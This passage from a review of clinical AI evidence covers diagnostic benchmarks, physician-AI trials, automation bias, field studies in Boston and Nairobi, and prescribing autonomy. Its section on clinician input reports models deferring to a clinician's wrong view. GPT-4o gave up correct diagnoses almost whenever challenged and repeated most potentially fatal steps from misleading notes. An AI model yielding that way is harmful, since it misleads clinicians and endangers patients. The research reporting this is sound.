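The 20 general models and four clinical tools in the main analysis made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors, but one published example involves an error of commission with a medicine. A woman with advanced melanoma had reacted so badly to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, that her blood pressure became unstable, but she wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and other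 drugs to dampen the reaction.

Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better than that, which matters where patients wait months for a specialist, but it is a weak test because few physicians would do nothing. Doing nothing can only cause harm by omission, so about 37 of the 100 cases must have included an action that was dangerous to leave out. If four-fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, it missed critical advice in roughly half of those cases.

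Some of the omissions are less serious than they sound, because many concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might handle without being told, and the marking was strict about advice that a plan implied but didn't state. All the models did worse on the variants, so irrelevant details affected their advice.

NOHARM labels each action by type, but its main score combines all the types, so it doesn't compare performance on diagnosis with performance on medicines. When Wu and colleagues removed one type at a time, including diagnostic tests and medicines, the ranking of the systems barely changed. The systems could still be weaker on medicines, because a weakness they all shared equally would not change the ranking. The scoring is also lenient about dosing, giving half credit to a plan with the right drug but the wrong dose or duration.

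### The advice physicians left out

In the randomised part of the study, 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine, each wrote plans for six of the cases. They did two with ordinary resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The study could therefore compare each physician's plans across the three conditions.

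Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The improvement was modest, partly because many physicians didn't use the AI. They sent GPT-5.4 at least one message in 222 of the 404 cases where AI was allowed. The gap was larger between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, but that comparison wasn't randomized. Physicians who chose to consult the model may have differed in skill or found the case harder.

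Even with help, the physicians scored below the best models working alone. When they consulted GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended appropriate actions that the physicians then left out of their plans. The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

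This weakens the idea that physicians readily take up a model's advice on management because they can add it to a list. They could do that here and still left out a lot. Some may have thought that reminding a patient to come back if the fever returned was too obvious to write down. The combined score is also a generous estimate of what teamwork could achieve. Copying every suggestion is a good strategy when most errors are omissions, but patients might not want the resulting tests and appointments. Unlike the research in Nairobi clinics, the study measured written plans, not what happened to patients.

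### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

A physician can miss out on a model's help by rejecting correct advice, or do worse by accepting wrong advice. Average scores don't show how often each happens. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted them separately. For each of 16 questions, 46 dermatology physicians gave an answer, saw one from CORA, a retrieval system that cites its sources, and then decided whether to change their own.

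In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician switched to the correct answer in 110 of these (64.3%). In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the correct answer in 31 (64.6%). These counts are enough to work out how other ways of using CORA would have performed.

| Way of answering | Correct |
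|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 82.6% |
| Copying CORA every time | 87.5% |
| Accepting CORA's answer only when it is right | 94.0% |

The physicians gained nearly 12 points with the model's help, but they would have scored higher by copying its answers. The bottom row is the reason to keep a physician involved, because the physicians and the model made different mistakes, and an ideal judge choosing between their answers could have avoided most of them. Nobody can tell in advance exactly which answers are right, so 94% is a ceiling and not a realistic target. Scores rose for all types of question, including diagnosis and treatment.

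The physicians relied partly on the citations to decide whether to accept CORA's answer. When CORA was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34.0% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's, and in 23 of 25 if they didn't. This doesn't prove that the citations misled them, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and someone already persuaded by the answer would be more inclined to see support for it.

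A randomised trial gives firmer evidence of automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of a model's output. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the advice on three cases contained errors the researchers had planted.

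The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. The course evidently didn't protect the physicians from these errors. However, models don't normally get half of their cases wrong, and a physician who met that many errors at work might soon stop trusting the tool. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

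Some research finds that physicians instead rely too little on AI. Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI system that was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, seeing the system's results did not improve their performance on average, because they gave those results too little weight. Rajpurkar calls this "automation neglect". Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms persists even after people learn that the algorithm is more accurate, and is strongest among highly trained experts.

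The two faults are opposites, so telling physicians to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would tend to reduce one and increase the other. Physicians need help telling good advice from bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation of why a diagnosis is likely can help physicians check it. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, letting physicians read the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. Physicians may find a fluent explanation just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

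### Giving the model a better role

The disappointing trial of GPT-4 on diagnosis led some of the same researchers to try a different arrangement. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticise both views. They tested it on 70 physicians, with the same six cases and scoring as in the earlier trial. One randomly assigned group saw the model's analysis before answering. The others answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

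The physicians who saw the model's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either assisted group. The ten-point gap between 85% and 75% compares randomly assigned groups. The rise from 75% to 82% is weaker evidence that the model helped, because some physicians might have improved just by looking at the case again.

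Everett and colleagues credit the new arrangement rather than a better model, since GPT-4 alone had scored about as well in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but a larger share of the physicians in this trial also used a language model at least weekly (39%, compared with 16% in the earlier trial).

Among physicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it. At least 96% of the physicians said the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, though that extra confidence was misplaced for the few whose answers got worse.

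The researchers had also told the model to work independently, but the physicians' answers still influenced it. Physicians who answered first had pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen any answers. Physicians may take the model's agreement as confirmation when it is partly repeating their own answers.

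### How a physician's opinion steers the model

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 versions of eight models echo a clinician's notes, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. No physicians took part in the conversations. The researchers gave each model each case alone, then with notes from an imaginary expert, and then with notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis. They told the models to do their own analysis each time.

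With the expert's notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. The notes contained that diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. With the misleading notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell.

The misleading notes also proposed next steps that could harm the patient, and clinicians had graded how severe the harm could be. Of the steps they judged potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of its 20 attempts at each case. Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%.

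Lopez and colleagues then had the imaginary clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if a model had chosen the wrong one, and for a plausible alternative if it had chosen correctly.

| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis | Gave up a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
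| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |

GPT-4o adopted the clinician's view almost regardless of who was right, so its agreement is of little use as a second opinion. GPT-5 with reasoning was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected correct arguments about three times in four, so a clinician would learn little from its continued disagreement. The models also differed in what changed their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 42.9% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for the alternative, and 73.9% of the time when the clinician simply asserted it.

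Some remedies are simple. When the misleading notes began with a statement that the clinician was not confident in them, the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested mostly recovered the accuracy they had lost, and they still benefited from an expert's notes. Running a case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful steps.

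For models that readily change their answers to match the user's, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's opinion before revealing one's own. This keeps the physician from influencing the model, but it may increase the model's influence on the physician. Everett and colleagues suspect that a model's answer is more persuasive to someone who hasn't yet formed a view. Software could avoid both problems by having the physician write down an answer first and withholding it from the model until the model has given its own. Physicians in Everett's second group also answered first, but the model had access to their answers before it began.

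## What happened with real patients

In nearly all the studies described so far, the model's answers had no effect on anyone's care. The patients were invented, or their treatment was already over, and nobody acted on the medication reviews that Normand and colleagues collected from NHS records. Two projects have put a model into working clinics. In Boston, patients answered questions from Google's AMIE before they saw a clinician. In Nairobi, a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes during the visit, first in a large rollout and then in a trial that followed patients for two weeks.

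### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice. Up to five days beforehand, each patient chatted by text with AMIE, which asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan of tests, treatment and follow-up, but only the researchers saw it.

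Eight weeks after the appointments, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the charts of the 98 patients who had attended, then settled on a final diagnosis for each. That diagnosis, or one very close to it, was first on AMIE's list for 55 patients (56%), among the first three for 73 (75%) and among the first seven for 88 (90%).

The study gives no comparable figure for the clinicians to set against AMIE's 90%, because it did not score their lists in the same way. The final diagnosis was also not fully independent of AMIE. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. That clinician may have read AMIE's list before the appointment. AMIE was slightly more accurate for these patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. The difference could be due to chance, or illnesses that clinicians don't test for could be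 easier to identify.

AMIE's confidence rose during each conversation, whether or not it reached the right diagnosis. Its confidence would therefore be a poor guide to which diagnoses a clinician should double-check.

Eight internists rated the lists and plans from AMIE and the clinicians without being told which were whose. To disguise the source, Brodeur and colleagues cut the two lists for each patient to the same length and had a Gemini model put the plans into a common format. This only partly worked. The raters offered a guess in 84% of cases and were correct in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right.

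The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the lists (P = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (P = 0.1) and safety (P = 1.0) of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (P = 0.003) and more cost-effective (P = 0.004). These P values seem to have been multiplied by five to correct for asking five questions at once. Without that correction, the value for appropriateness would be about 0.02, so there may well be a real difference that 98 patients were too few to confirm. The raters judged each plan as a whole, so their ratings don't show how well AMIE chose medicines.

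The two sides worked from very different information.

| | AMIE | Treating clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Text chat | In person or by telehealth |
| Medical records | No | Yes |
| Physical examination | No | Yes, if the patient came in |
| The other side's work | No | AMIE's transcript, summary and list of diagnoses |

Physicians in the studies with actors had to type in a chat window. The clinicians in this study did not, and AMIE's lead disappeared. But the study compared AMIE working alone with clinicians who sometimes had its help. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the clinicians had not had a chance to read its output. In 57% of the other 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

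AMIE's plans may have cost more because it lacked information. A clinician who has listened to a patient's chest and read last year's scan can rule out possibilities that AMIE still has to test for. Another possible explanation is that models order too much in general. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. If so, instructions can probably reduce the excess, since one version of Microsoft's diagnostic panel spent less than physicians once it was given a budget.

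### Why 100 patients cannot establish safety

A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE seemed likely to cause harm, or if the patient asked. Nobody had to stop a chat, but the supervisor stepped in with a remark three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming.

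None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is a good result, but the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be fairly high. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). The study can therefore only rule out rates much above 3%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

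The study also had a single arm, so every patient used AMIE and no similar group went straight to the clinician. Two patients never had their appointment, one because her symptoms had gone and one because she was outside Massachusetts on the day of a telehealth visit. Patients miss appointments for such reasons anyway, so without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether AMIE makes missed appointments, or anything more serious, more common.

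The patients were also at lower risk than average. Staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises a real emergency. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, and two people had to drop out partway through because they turned out to want help with those rather than the complaint they had booked for. Participants needed a computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. Supervisors noticed that older people took longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long lists of medicines. Medication errors are most likely in these patients, and the study included relatively few of them.

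Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the research. Brodeur and colleagues call it a feasibility study, and it succeeded as one, because 100 of the 114 patients who started with AMIE finished.

### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. The results from Penda are therefore about clinicians with less training than physicians. In Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda and OpenAI describe a tool called AI Consult, which works without anyone having to ask it a question:

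1. When the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, along with local guidelines and examples.
2. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
3. Green shows as a tick. Yellow shows as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.
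4. If the officer changes the entry, the check runs again. The officer makes every decision.

An earlier version had waited for officers to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

Korom and colleagues switched the tool on for a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics and collected data on 39,849 visits, although the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. Then 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

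The error rates in this table are approximate, because they come from working backwards from the published reductions.

| | Relative reduction in errors | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 57% | 50% |

The tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% in relative terms. In absolute terms, it prevented more treatment errors (about seven per 100 visits) than diagnostic errors (between five and six), because treatment errors were more common. The confidence intervals for the two percentages overlap heavily (6.9% to 24.2% for diagnosis, 6.8% to 18.3% for treatment), so the difference between them is uncertain.

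Treatment errors, found in half of all visits, included leaving out advice or a follow-up plan as well as prescribing the wrong drug, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. When two physicians read the same notes, their agreement on whether there was an error was not far above chance (kappa 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). The difference between the groups is more trustworthy than the totals because the same raters judged both without knowing which was which.

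A more serious problem is that the raters judged the notes, not the visits. An officer who checked a child's ears but didn't write it down would appear not to have checked. A tool that prompts for fuller notes would therefore reduce apparent errors even if the care stayed the same. This is most likely in history-taking, which improved the most. Fuller notes explain the treatment result less convincingly, because the raters also reported fewer wrong medicines.

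Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the tool's first month, a change that could have been chance. Officers using the tool left red alerts unresolved nearly as often as the group that never saw them. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached people individually and showed officers how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20%, against 40% in the other group. Physicians in the written-case trials also often left out a model's good suggestions, and Penda's experience suggests that management can change this.

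Raters found errors less often in visits where the last check was green, but they still found some. They found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. For diagnosis, the figures were 20.5% and 46.2%.

Eight days after the visit, Penda's staff phoned the patients, and fewer than four in ten answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

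### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the same tool again in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians decided which events qualified without knowing which group the patient was in.

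Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (P = 0.13).

The raw rate was slightly worse with the tool and the adjusted rate was better, probably because the two groups worked in different places. At one clinic, Zimmerman, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. If a clinic like that has sicker patients, the group that works there more will look worse before adjustment.

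The trial was big enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so its result makes a large short-term benefit unlikely. But the earlier study gave no reason to expect so large an effect. If failures fell by the same 12.7% as treatment errors had, the rate would go from 2% to about 1.75%, and a trial would need well over 100,000 patients to detect that reliably. Most minor illnesses also get better whatever the clinician does, which presumably explains why raters found treatment errors in half of visits when only one patient in 50 had a treatment failure.

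The trial's results on the quality of decisions were consistent with the earlier study's. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. These results show no sign that a model helps less with treatment than with diagnosis. The results for particular medicines were less encouraging.

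| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients whose antibiotic treatment was correct, including giving none | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| Faulty prescriptions where an antibiotic was appropriate | 14 of 48 (29%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Antimalarials given after a negative test or no test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure who started treatment | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |

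All of these differences could easily be due to chance, but the groups are also too small to rule out a useful effect. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that giving antibiotics for fever is too ingrained a habit for an alert to change. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents a patient, more than the four cents GPT-4o cost, but the researchers added that analysis afterwards.

The officers also often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4%. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so its results probably reflect what happens when a clinic installs one and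 lets staff decide whether to use it. The trial also started four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

Some benefits would be hard to measure in any such trial. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch it, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. "That child would have just gone home," she says. One case proves little, but a baby like this might have seemed well for the next 14 days and been counted as a success in either group.

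A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but that alone would not make officers follow it. Penda's trial also provides almost no evidence about elderly people on many medicines, such as Mrs Hale, because only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis were over 55.

### Certified software that saved time

In September 2026 several outlets reported a randomised trial, called ALLIANCE, in which diagnostic software certified for use in Europe made physicians faster but no more accurate. No patients took part, so the trial belongs with the written-case studies. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues posted the original paper on medRxiv, a preprint site.

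The software, Prof. Valmed, is a language model with retrieval, according to the title of the trial's registration (Veeva's *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*). MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that in March 2025 it received the CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use in the European Union. The software did not beat an ordinary search in this trial, but certification did not require it to.

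The trial gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three published cases of uncommon diseases, such as Cogan syndrome, which inflames the eyes and inner ears. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. One group used Prof. Valmed, and the other could use anything except a language model.

| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
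| Correct first diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives before-and-after figures showing that both groups improved by about 11 or 12 points. The group with the software did so in less than half the time. Without the before-and-after figures, the trial might look like evidence that the software was useless. The ten-point lead on the first three diagnoses could be due to chance (P = 0.291).

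Working alone, Prof. Valmed also put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of attempts, so it could offer little help to anyone who could search well. Both groups were overconfident, and Prof. Valmed's users had an average confidence of 57% in diagnoses that were right a third of the time. Knitza and colleagues also report signs that physicians relied on the software too much, while relying on it too little was uncommon.

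It is uncertain whether the 112-second figure would be the same in a clinic, because these physicians worked from a short description, while a physician with a real patient has to gather the facts first. In Nairobi, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. ALLIANCE tested diagnosis but not treatment.

### Measuring harm from medicines

The Nairobi trial comes closest to testing whether a model makes prescribing safer for real patients, but it included antibiotics and antimalarials only as secondary outcomes. There seems to be no published trial large enough to show whether a model prevents harm from medicines.

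Such a trial could be a feasible size if it measured preventable harm from medicines. Normand and colleagues cite an estimate that this harm affects around 5% of patients, more than twice the rate of treatment failure at Penda. If a model cut the harm by a fifth, to 4%, a trial with about 20,000 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, using the Nairobi trial's allowance for similarity among patients who see the same clinician. That is roughly twice as many patients as Agweyu and colleagues enrolled in three months. A trial of older people on many medicines could be smaller, because they have more to gain.

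## How much independence to allow for each clinical task

Clinics and regulators are deciding what models may do without waiting for larger trials. Wu and colleagues cite a figure of about two-thirds for the share of American physicians who use models, but it doesn't measure how many rely on them when choosing a drug. In Utah, one company's software recommends whether to renew prescriptions, and another company's software began drafting new ones in the autumn of 2026.

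### How much a physician should do

The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians, which represents internists, want AI to support physicians, not act alone. Medical Economics reports that the AMA promotes the term "augmented intelligence" to make this point. Their best argument is that a physician often has information the model lacks. In the NHS reviews, the model recommended insulin for a woman who was already getting it from a hospital, a mistake a local doctor would not have made. Physicians and models also make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. And patients harmed by a decision can hold a licensed person to account.

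Brodeur and colleagues, who ran the *Science* study, see a use for models now as a second opinion on diagnosis, but want trials with real patients before models do more. The magazine Reason quotes Peter Brodeur as saying that "humans should be the ultimate baseline". A second opinion can help now with diagnosis, the task that models do best, while a physician who has seen the patient still decides. The trial in Nairobi is a good reason to wait before going further, because experts rated decisions made with the tool more highly but patients did not clearly do better.

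Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI working alone may soon give better care than physicians who use AI. They expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030. They cite, among other evidence, a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI. These patients reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. Insulin dosing may be unusually easy to automate, because the patient's blood sugar readings soon show whether the last dose was too high or too low.

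Emanuel and his co-authors also think that physicians who supervise a model that outperforms them will make its results worse. Medical Economics describes two reviews that they cite. The 2024 review covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that people working with AI did better than people alone when the people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed them. The 2025 review covered 52 clinical studies and found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. Emanuel's group adds that physicians may lose skills they no longer practise, as endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies already have, and that this would make them less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

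Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Physicians' associations have an interest in the answer too. The four authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for example at diagnosing atrial fibrillation that comes and goes.

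### When checking makes things worse

A reviewer corrects some of a model's errors but also overrules some of its right answers. Suppose a physician corrects 60% of the errors and overrules 5% of the right answers. The net effect over 1,000 decisions then depends on how accurate the model was before review.

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the physician corrects | 120 of 200 | 30 of 50 |
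| Right answers the physician spoils | 40 of 800 | 48 of 950 |
| Right answers before review | 800 | 950 |
| Right answers after review | 880 | 932 |

The same physician, with the same skill, helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one. Review improves accuracy only if:

error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of right answers spoiled

With these numbers, that happens when the model is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. It did not happen with the dermatology physicians who used CORA, who would have scored higher by copying its answers.

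This is a strong argument, but it counts every error equally. If two of the 30 corrected errors would have killed someone, and most of the 48 spoiled answers led only to an unnecessary phone call, the review was worth having. The argument also assumes that the physician and the model have the same information, as they do in most written-case studies. Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine with chess, where AI alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017, but both sides in chess can see the whole board. A physician can examine the patient, read old letters and phone the pharmacy, so may correct errors that a reviewer with only the case summary would miss.

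### Four tasks compared

The number of errors that reach patients depends on how often the tool is wrong and what share of its errors someone catches in time. A tool that is wrong in 10% of cases, with a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten, lets through ten errors per 1,000 cases, the same number as an unreviewed tool that is wrong in 1% of cases. How much those errors matter depends on how severe they are and whether the harm is reversible.

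| Task | A typical error | Who might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion on a diagnosis | Leaving out the right disease, or arguing well for a wrong one | The physician, before acting on it |
| Medication alert | Warning about a safe prescription, or missing a dangerous one | The physician or pharmacist for a false warning, often nobody for a miss |
| Prescription renewal | Continuing a drug or dose that no longer suits the patient | The pharmacist, or a physician at the next visit |
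| New prescription | Treating the wrong disease, or choosing an unsuitable drug | The pharmacist, who may not know the diagnosis |

AI needs the least restriction when it gives a physician a second opinion. Its errors may be common, but they don't affect the patient unless the physician acts on them. The main danger is that the physician drops a correct diagnosis after reading a persuasive wrong one.

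If an AI tool fails to flag a medication error, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, as long as people keep checking prescriptions as carefully as they did before. But they may become less careful. A pharmacist who comes to treat the absence of an alert as proof that a prescription is safe will miss the same errors as the tool.

Renewals still involve a decision, though they look easier than new prescriptions because another clinician has already chosen the drug. Suppose Mrs Hale had started apixaban at 79, when she met only one of the label's conditions for a lower dose, low weight, and the standard 5 mg twice a day was right. When she turned 80, she met a second condition, and the right dose became 2.5 mg twice a day. Her bottle, pharmacy record and last prescription would all still list 5 mg, so software that only checked them against one another would renew twice the right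 dose.

Refusing to renew a prescription also has risks. If Mrs Hale ran out of apixaban while she waited for an appointment, she would lose her protection against stroke. A cautious system therefore needs a physician who can take over quickly.

How much independence is safe probably depends more on the drug and the patient than on whether the prescription is new or a renewal. A new prescription for a mild acne cream does little damage if the cream doesn't work or irritates the skin, because the patient can stop using it. The wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a bleed in the brain, even when the prescription is a renewal.

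### What 1,000 medication reviews would produce

The NHS medication reviews supply figures for working out how much checking an alert system creates. The model's sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 83.1%. Suppose a clinic runs it on 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have a medication problem:

- It flags all 100 patients who have a problem.
- It also flags 16.9% of the 900 who don't, which is about 152 patients.

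The pharmacist gets 252 alerts, and only 40% are real. Checking them at ten minutes each takes 42 hours, including 25 hours spent on patients who need nothing, but reviewing everyone would take 167 hours. The model would save a lot of work, as long as the pharmacist keeps reading each alert carefully after finding that three in five are false.

In the NHS study, the model both identified every problem and proposed the right action for only about a third of the patients who had a problem. If that rate held here, the pharmacist could accept about 34 of the 252 alerts as written. In the other real alerts, they would have to correct the description of the problem, the proposed action or both.

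The share of real alerts changes with the patients, even though the model stays the same.

| Patients with a problem | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 166 | 11% |
| 10% | 100 | 152 | 40% |
| 41.5% | 415 | 99 | 81% |

The last row uses Normand and colleagues' estimate for the general population, which is much higher than the assumed 10%. If that estimate is right, most alerts would be worth reading. A clinic could also raise that share by running the model only on older patients who take many medicines, though the model's advice was worse for them. If 10% of patients are affected, specificity would have to reach about 98.8% for nine in ten alerts to be real.

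The 748 patients without an alert are a harder problem, because the 100% sensitivity is probably too high. If the true figure were 95%, the model would have cleared five patients who had a problem, and nobody would review them. A pharmacist who checked a random 10% of the cleared records would be more likely than not to find none of the five.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has a programme that lets the state set aside some of its own rules while a company tests an AI product. Its first clinical test is with Doctronic, a company that also runs a free health chatbot. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the process for a renewal runs as follows:

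1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the label and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
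4. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician.

The software can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of about 190 drugs included apixaban, so Mrs Hale could have used the software. The third step might catch her outdated dose, but only if the software checked her age and weight together.

The state planned to reduce supervision in three phases. Physicians would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after the software had issued it. After that, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

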